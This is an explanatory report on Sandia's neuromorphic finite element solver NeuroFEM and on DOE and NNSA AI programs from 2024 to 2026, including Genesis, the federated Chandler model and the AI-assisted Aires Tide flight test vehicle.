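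Theilman and Aimone took the basic design from a 2013 neuroscience model of spiking networks, but a direct copy settled slightly away from the right answer. A heater has the same fault if its output depends only on how far the room is below the target temperature. It switches off at the target, so a room that loses heat always stays a little too cold. In NeuroFEM the readout leaks in the same way, so some error has to remain to keep the neurons firing. Theilman and Aimone fixed this by having each neuron also add up its past error. This running total, called the integral term, keeps adjusting the output until the error is gone.

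The network is not trained, because A, b and Γ determine every weight and input. Engineers can therefore verify it as they would any other physics code. They can also change b while the network is running, and it will move to the new solution. Changing the matrix A requires changing the weights, which could be a drawback for materials that soften or deform permanently, because A then changes during the calculation.

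### Accuracy and scaling

Theilman and Aimone tested NeuroFEM on the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat flow and electric fields, using a problem on a flat disk with a known solution. They ran simulations on an ordinary processor with meshes of about 100 to 10,000 points. The errors shrank on finer meshes much as a conventional solver's did.

The network was less accurate on a real Loihi 2 chip, which stores each weight in only 8 bits. Its solutions differed from the conventional ones by about 4 percent on average and 8 percent at most for meshes of 103 to 967 points on one chip. A 4 percent error in a peak temperature of 400 degrees would be 16 degrees, which might be acceptable for a first estimate but would take up much of the safety margin for a part that fails at 420. Networks with 16 neurons per point did not converge reliably on meshes of fewer than about 200 points, probably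 because rounding disturbs such small networks too much.

In the preprint's abstract, Theilman and Aimone called the accuracy "comparable" with that of standard methods. The journal version, *Solving sparse finite element problems on neuromorphic hardware*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* later in 2025. In its abstract, they called the accuracy "meaningful", which better describes the chip's results.

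NeuroFEM scaled well across chips. On a machine with 32 Loihi 2 chips, doubling the number of cores nearly halved the running time, up to a total speedup of roughly 200 to 600 times, depending on the mesh. This implies that over 99 percent of the calculation can run in parallel, because even 1 percent of sequential work would limit the speedup to 100 times. The speedups are relative to an extrapolated single-core time, since no single core has enough memory to hold the whole network. Hala Point has 36 times as many chips as the test machine.

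The team also solved a three-dimensional problem, how a solid object sags under its own weight, using standard engineering software to set up the equations. They simulated 29,016 neurons on a conventional processor rather than a neuromorphic chip. Others have since tried the approach on different hardware. A June 2026 conference poster, *CSR to SNN Pipelines for Neuro-Inspired Platforms*, describes software that converts finite element equations into spiking networks and runs them on SpiNNaker2, the type of chip in NERL Braunfels.

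### How much energy it saves

Theilman and Aimone measured the energy needed per solution by reversing the sign of b every 4,096 time steps, which forced the network to move to a new solution, and comparing this with a run in which b stayed the same. The run with reversals used at most about 80 millijoules more per solution for meshes of up to about 1,000 points, except for one small mesh of 196 points. That mesh used 89 millijoules more, but it was in the range where the network was unreliable.

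That figure leaves out the energy needed to keep the network firing between changes. Adding it gives a rather high upper limit, because NeuroFEM runs for a fixed time and does not stop when it reaches the solution. For comparison, the team ran conjugate gradient, a standard method for such equations, on an Intel Xeon processor. The Xeon was 10 to 20 times faster than Loihi 2. The team assumed the Xeon drew 100 watts and did not measure its energy use.

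| Mesh | Conjugate gradient | NeuroFEM, full run | NeuroFEM, extra energy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 points, 8 neurons each, one chip | 0.5 J | 0.3 J | 0.05 J |
| About 20,000 points, 32 chips | 20 J | 15 J | not reported |

On the smaller mesh, NeuroFEM's advantage is therefore between a factor of 1.7 and 10. Theilman and Aimone expect the advantage to grow with the size of the problem. In the full-run figures so far, the ratio instead falls to 1.3 on the larger mesh, although that run also included overhead from communication among 32 chips.

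An advantage of a factor of 1.3 or 1.7 could easily disappear with a better measurement. The Xeon, a 2012 model, may have drawn less than 100 watts, and a newer processor would probably use less energy for the same work. Conjugate gradient ran until the remaining error in the equations was one part in a thousand, so it could have stopped sooner if the team had accepted an answer as rough as the chip's. However, Loihi 2 is a research chip, while engineers have had decades to optimize conventional solvers. A version of NeuroFEM that stopped on time would also use less energy.

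Sandia's January 2026 press release, *Nature-inspired computers are shockingly good at math*, suggested that neuromorphic systems might run large simulations "with far less power than conventional supercomputers." It is easier for these systems to outperform conventional computers on power than on energy, which also depends on running time. Loihi 2 draws about 1 watt, but a chip that draws a hundredth of the power and takes 20 times as long still uses a fifth of the energy. In the preprint, Theilman and Aimone advised relying more on how resource use scales than on direct comparisons of energy.

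### Which problems should benefit

Aimone's paper on scaling, which he revised in March 2026, gives a theory of when to expect savings. A conventional computer's energy use grows with the total number of operations and memory accesses. A neuromorphic computer's energy use grows with activity:

energy ∝ sum over all time steps of (neurons updated + synapses carrying a spike)

On a mesh with 1,000 points, a conventional program that updates every point at each of 100 steps makes 100,000 updates. If the number of points that still need updating halved every 10 steps, an ideal neuromorphic version would make about 20,000. A conventional program can skip finished points too, but keeping track of them takes extra work.

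This favors solvers whose activity falls as they approach an answer, random sampling, and network searches in which only the frontier is active, but not the dense layers common in today's AI models. A layer that connects 10,000 inputs to 10,000 outputs needs 100 million synapses, and a large share of them are active each time it runs. Aimone expects no scaling advantage for such layers unless designers can make the activity sparse. He also concludes that there is probably no advantage that holds for every algorithm.

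In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in running time when they ran a model of a fruit fly's whole brain, about 140,000 neurons, on 12 chips. When few neurons were active, the chips simulated one second of brain activity in 0.054 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds on a conventional simulator. The chips were only 2.4 times faster than the simulator when every neuron fired about 40 times a second.

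NeuroFEM only partly meets Aimone's condition. Its network keeps firing after reaching the solution because the readout would otherwise decay. In the one-chip estimates above, about five-sixths of the energy went to running the network and chip, whether or not b had changed. Stopping the run at the right moment would reduce energy use, as would a design in which a settled network needs fewer spikes.

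### Losing neurons and spikes

Besides energy use, error tolerance is a possible reason to use such hardware. Computers inside vehicles or remote sensors may face radiation, interference and extreme temperatures, and have little power to spare for error correction. A single flipped bit can disrupt a conventional solver such as conjugate gradient. NeuroFEM might tolerate such errors better because it spreads each value over a group of neurons.

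In *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm*, Theilman and Aimone (2026) tested how well a neuromorphic algorithm tolerates the loss of neurons, using simulations of a Poisson problem on a square. They disabled randomly chosen neurons before each run and compared the result with a conventional solution, averaging five trials per setting. With 16 neurons per mesh point, the network could lose up to 32 percent of its neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. The remaining neurons compensated by firing faster, which works until they would have to fire more than once per time step.

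At 50 percent neuron loss, the errors were concentrated at a few points that had lost too many neurons by chance. Each point has eight neurons that push up and eight that push down, and at 50 percent the chance of losing all of one kind is about 1 in 128. A mesh of 1,000 points would have about eight points where this happened. At 32 percent the chance falls to about 1 in 4,500, so a mesh of 1,000 points would usually have none, but a mesh of a million would have more than 200. Large simulations may therefore need more neurons per point to tolerate the same losses.

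In a separate test, also with five trials, the team deleted random spikes at every time step. The network could lose up to 90 percent of them without an "appreciable" drop in accuracy, meaning that the error stayed within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard for engineering, but the result suggests that a chip could deliberately send fewer spikes to save energy when a rough answer is enough.

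Five trials can show a typical result but not reliably catch a rare failure. If a setting failed in one run out of five, all five trials would still succeed about a third of the time. The team also did not reproduce the fault patterns of any particular chip or test random variation in the weights and signals of analog circuits. Analog circuits could make the neurons more efficient, but this variation is one of their main weaknesses.

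## National AI programs and weapons engineering, 2024 to 2026

In spring 2024, soon after Hala Point arrived at Sandia, DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a large program to develop AI at all 17 of its laboratories. FASST never got its own funding, but much of the plan returned in November 2025 as the Genesis Mission. Under that program, Sandia has helped build a flight test vehicle designed with AI.

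### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

In July, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out the department's plan to prepare data from its research facilities for training AI, build more energy-efficient supercomputers, and develop foundation models, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

Jennifer Gaudioso, who directs Sandia's computing research center, made the case for the laboratories to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on June 4, 2024. "The data is really at the heart of AI," Gaudioso said, according to Sandia Lab News (2024), and the scientists who produce the data know how to interpret them. In written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), Gaudioso explained that Sandia looks for AI research areas where it has or could build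 technical strength, where government agencies have a strong need, and where industry is unlikely to supply the tools.

In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to establish FASST. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) called for at least eight research centers, each with at least $30 million a year. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, puts funding for the whole program at $2.4 billion a year for five years. A Senate committee approved an amended version in November, but the bill never became law.

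The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024) reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee endorsed FASST and recommended a new $100 million budget line for AI, about 4 percent of the yearly sum in the other bill. This was also only a committee proposal. In November 2024, the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood noted that FASST had no funding. The think tank IFP later wrote in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that FASST "never got beyond the planning stage."

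President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. Like FASST, it combines DOE's data, supercomputers and AI models, but it also aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Without waiting for Congress to fund the program separately, DOE announced more than $320 million for the work in December, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025).

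IFP found that most of the Genesis money came from DOE's regular budget or from LDRD, the type of fund that paid for griDNA. A July 2025 law supplied another $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA. IFP also criticized the program for pursuing 26 scattered goals while building a general platform, and urged DOE to choose a few goals with measurable results.

For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing and proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.11 billion. The House spending bill included no money for the new office, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026)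 in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

### A private chat tool

By the time Congress considered FASST, Sandia's staff already had an internal chatbot, SandiaAI Chat. Questions typed into a public chatbot go to a company's computers and can by themselves reveal what a weapons laboratory is working on. SandiaAI Chat uses the technology behind ChatGPT in a part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that Sandia controls. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the staff's questions, and nobody uses them to train public models, according to *Efficiency first* (Buntz, 2025).

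Sandia's generative AI platform accepts sensitive but not classified information. AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform* reported that nearly every employee and contractor had tried it at least once. The article's examples of time saved were writing emails and filling in performance forms, where a person can easily correct a mistake. Software flags questions that suggest misuse, and the staff who reviewed the flagged questions had found only false alarms. Sandia later let users upload their own data for analysis.

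### Wafer-sized chips

Sandia works with Cerebras Systems on behalf of all three NNSA laboratories and has a cluster of Cerebras machines called Kingfisher. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer, a disk of silicon that chipmakers normally cut into many processors. This lets data move between hundreds of thousands of small cores without leaving the silicon.

In December 2024, Cerebras (2024) announced that Sandia researchers had started training a trillion-parameter model on a single CS-3 system. Models of that size usually need thousands of GPUs. The demonstration tested only whether one system could handle such a model. Training it to a useful standard on a single machine would take a very long time.

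Sandia News reported that the Cerebras work outperformed exascale computers, which do at least a billion billion calculations per second, by a factor of 750 in molecular dynamics. These simulations calculate the forces between atoms, move every atom slightly, and repeat. Each step typically covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a billion steps cover only a millionth of a second.

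Each step depends on the one before, so a computer cannot work on them all at once. It can divide the atoms among more processors, but the processors eventually spend most of their time exchanging data. On a wafer, the cores that handle neighboring atoms can sit next to each other, which makes the exchange much faster. With a 750-fold speedup, a run that takes two years on an exascale machine would take about a day on the wafer.

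Other weapons simulations may gain much less, especially if they need more memory than the wafer has. Sandia made memory capacity a focus of the next round of work, according to its *The Advanced Memory Technology program kicks off round three with Cerebras*. More memory would let the hardware run the complex simulations that stockpile stewardship depends on.

### One model from three laboratories' data

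Commercial language models often answer questions about nuclear weapons work poorly because the relevant documents are not public. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore each have such documents but cannot easily share them, even with one another. By December 2025, a Sandia-led team had a prototype model called Chandler that learns from all three collections while each stays at its own laboratory. The Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program paid for it. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the aim is to shorten weapons modernization programs, which take more than a decade.

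The method is federated learning. Each laboratory starts with an identical copy of a model and trains it on its own data, which changes the model's weights. The laboratories then send the weights, but no documents, to be averaged into a new model. Everyone receives that model and trains it again. If laboratory k has nₖ training examples out of a total of n, and its training produces weights wₖ, the usual rule for the new weights is

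w = sum over laboratories of (nₖ/n) × wₖ

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and the three laboratories, which have equal amounts of data, change it to 0.56, 0.53 and 0.44. The software averages these values to get a new weight of 0.51, and it does the same for each of the billions of weights in a real model.

With the simplest training method, averaging after every step would give the same result as pooling the data. The laboratories cannot average that often in practice, because one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes. They train for many steps between exchanges, so each copy drifts toward its own laboratory's data. The average may then be worse than a model trained on all the data together.

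To measure that loss, the team needed data it was free to pool. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes a test with about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific preprints posted since January 2024. The base models, from Meta's Llama 3 family, had a data cutoff of December 2023, so they had not been trained on these papers. The team split the papers into three equal parts and compared three ways of training.

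| Model size | All data at one site | Sandia's third only | Federated, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished |

The 70-billion-parameter runs took less time than the 8-billion-parameter runs because they used more processors. Federated training was faster than training at one site because three laboratories worked at once, but it still took well over a third of the single-site time. Some of the extra hours may have been spent waiting in the queue for a supercomputer. Carlson gave no scores for the quality of the resulting models, so these results don't show whether averaging made them worse.

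Large runs were also fragile because a failure at one site could stop them. The laboratories' computers had to stay synchronized throughout, even though they exchanged data only a small fraction of the time.

Language models can memorize passages from their training data, so a user at one laboratory might get Chandler to repeat a passage from another laboratory's documents, even though each laboratory keeps its own documents. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* listed preventing such leaks as a subject for further research. Preventing them matters most for classified data, on which NNSA eventually wants to train such models.

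### Sandia's part in the Genesis Mission

Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the Chandler project, is also national co-lead for infrastructure on the Genesis platform, which is meant to give researchers at all 17 laboratories a common way to use supercomputers, cloud services, data and experimental equipment. In *Genesis Mission Platform and National Security Applications*, the summary of a talk, Rajamanickam described AI agents that propose hypotheses, run simulations or experiments, and learn from the results. This is harder in classified work, because an agent with access to several laboratories' files must not pass information to people without permission to see it. Carlson's team is reusing Chandler's training setup on the platform for models that learn to solve physics equations.

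In July 2026, DOE chose Sandia to lead six Genesis research projects and join 17 others. Five of the six concern energy or earth science, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*. The five cover materials for fusion reactors, mapping critical minerals during drilling, flows such as wind and combustion, how airborne particles affect clouds, and underground processes that affect geothermal energy.

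Sandia's weapons work with AI has separate funding, so that list is a poor guide to it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* restricts NNSA's AI spending to its nuclear security missions.

The sixth project, Agent Bayes, is about scientific reasoning in general. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each theory and update it as evidence comes in. Suppose an engineer thinks heat and vibration are equally likely to be cracking a weld. In a planned experiment, a sample would crack 80 percent of the time if heat were to blame and 20 percent if vibration were. If the sample cracks, the probability that heat is to blame rises to

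(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second cracked sample would raise it to about 94 percent. The same arithmetic helps the engineer choose experiments, because a test in which both theories predict the same result would leave the estimate at 50 percent.

Real problems involve many theories and uncertain measurements, so scientists usually need a statistician's help. Tommie Catanach's team at Sandia wants an AI system to do much of that work. The team has nine months and between $500,000 and $750,000, according to *Inside the Genesis Mission's first cohort* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). To compete for a second phase worth $6 million to $15 million, it must show that its system has an advantage over existing tools. Catanach has chosen to compare the system with a simple AI version of it and with the default use of existing statistical programming languages. Catanach is used to three-year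 projects and expects that showing an advantage in nine months will be difficult.

### Aires Tide

NNSA's first showpiece for Genesis was Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle. Engineers fly such vehicles to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Sandia worked on it with Los Alamos, Livermore and the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes nonnuclear weapon parts.

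Engineers normally set up each simulation of a design themselves, study the result, change the design and start again. For Aires Tide, the team connected AI to its simulation tools. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Sandia's project lead, Daniel Turner, gave the example of a structure that had to hold the payload in place without getting too hot in flight. The AI ran simulations of possible designs, compared the results and gave the engineers several options. It also helped them decide where to put sensors and power components. The team used an OpenAI model and ran the heat flow and vibration calculations on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer.

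The largest version is 11 feet tall and made of Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel, chromium and iron. The printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts the required pattern with lasers, and repeats this for thousands of layers. The team divided the hollow cone into seven pieces that fitted inside one another like a stack of paper cups, so the printer could build all seven at once. Printing took less than six days, and workers then separated the pieces and assembled the cone.

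The work ran from October 2025 to March 2026. In May, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon about 32,000 feet above Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The vehicles carried flight controls to keep them stable and sensors to measure shock and vibration. NNSA called both flights successful, and the team recovered one of the two vehicles.

The drops could not reproduce the heat of a long-range missile flight. Even without air resistance, an object falling 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 meters per second. A warhead from an intercontinental missile reenters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 meters per second, with about 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram to dissipate.

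The published figures for time saved do not quite agree. NNSA (2026) said the product was seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* compares five months with about two years, a factor of nearly five. Five months would be seven times faster only if the usual process took almost three years. NNSA may have been comparing a different part of the work, but it did not explain its calculation.

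Both organizations put the cost at one-fifteenth of the traditional cost. They did not give dollar amounts in their announcements or say whether the figure includes staff time or supercomputer use. They also did not separate the savings from AI from the savings from 3D printing. Nesting the seven pieces would have saved time regardless of how the engineers had designed them.

It is also doubtful how much of the credit belongs to Genesis. Work on Aires Tide began at least three weeks before the president ordered the Mission, and DOE announced its first major awards for the platform in December. The project is better evidence for the value of connecting AI to simulation tools and supercomputers that the laboratories already had.

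### From a demonstrator to a weapon part

Sandia described Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that it did not intend for production. A demonstrator has to work well enough to show that an approach is feasible, but before a part goes into a weapon, engineers need evidence that every copy will meet its requirements, even after years of storage and exposure to heat, shock and radiation. Weapons must also be safe. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, said in May 2025 that a nuclear weapon must work when the president authorizes it "and never under any other circumstances."

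Two flights provide very little of that evidence, because even if both succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Engineers would also have to show that the printer makes the same part each time, since small hidden pores can weaken printed metal. A test vehicle is a sensible place to try the method because a failure would mean losing a vehicle and some data without making a weapon less reliable.

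Using AI to search for designs also makes the accuracy of the simulations more important. If a simulation's temperatures can be 10 percent too high or too low, and the AI picks the coolest of a hundred similar designs, it will probably pick one whose temperature the simulation underestimated. The more designs it tries, the more likely this becomes. Engineers can catch the error by testing the chosen design physically or with a different simulation, much as the credibility checks for machine-learning models require new data.

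NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams said the new approach kept "human judgment firmly at the center." According to Turner, people set the goals and chose among the options. But an engineer who sees only a few options may not know why the AI rejected the rest. Williams's assurance would be easier to assess if NNSA specified which results engineers must check themselves and who can reject a design.

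Sandia presented Aires Tide as a way to run more flight tests for the existing stockpile and as a step toward designing new weapons faster and at lower cost. Cheaper tests could reveal problems in old weapons sooner, but faster development of new ones could prompt other countries to speed up their own. Kenny Evans, a science policy researcher at Rice University, raised a related concern about Genesis in the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Labs is 'well positioned' for Trump's Genesis Mission*. He warned that viewing AI only in terms of economic and national security "can be dangerous" because the United States could lose the benefits of scientific cooperation with China.
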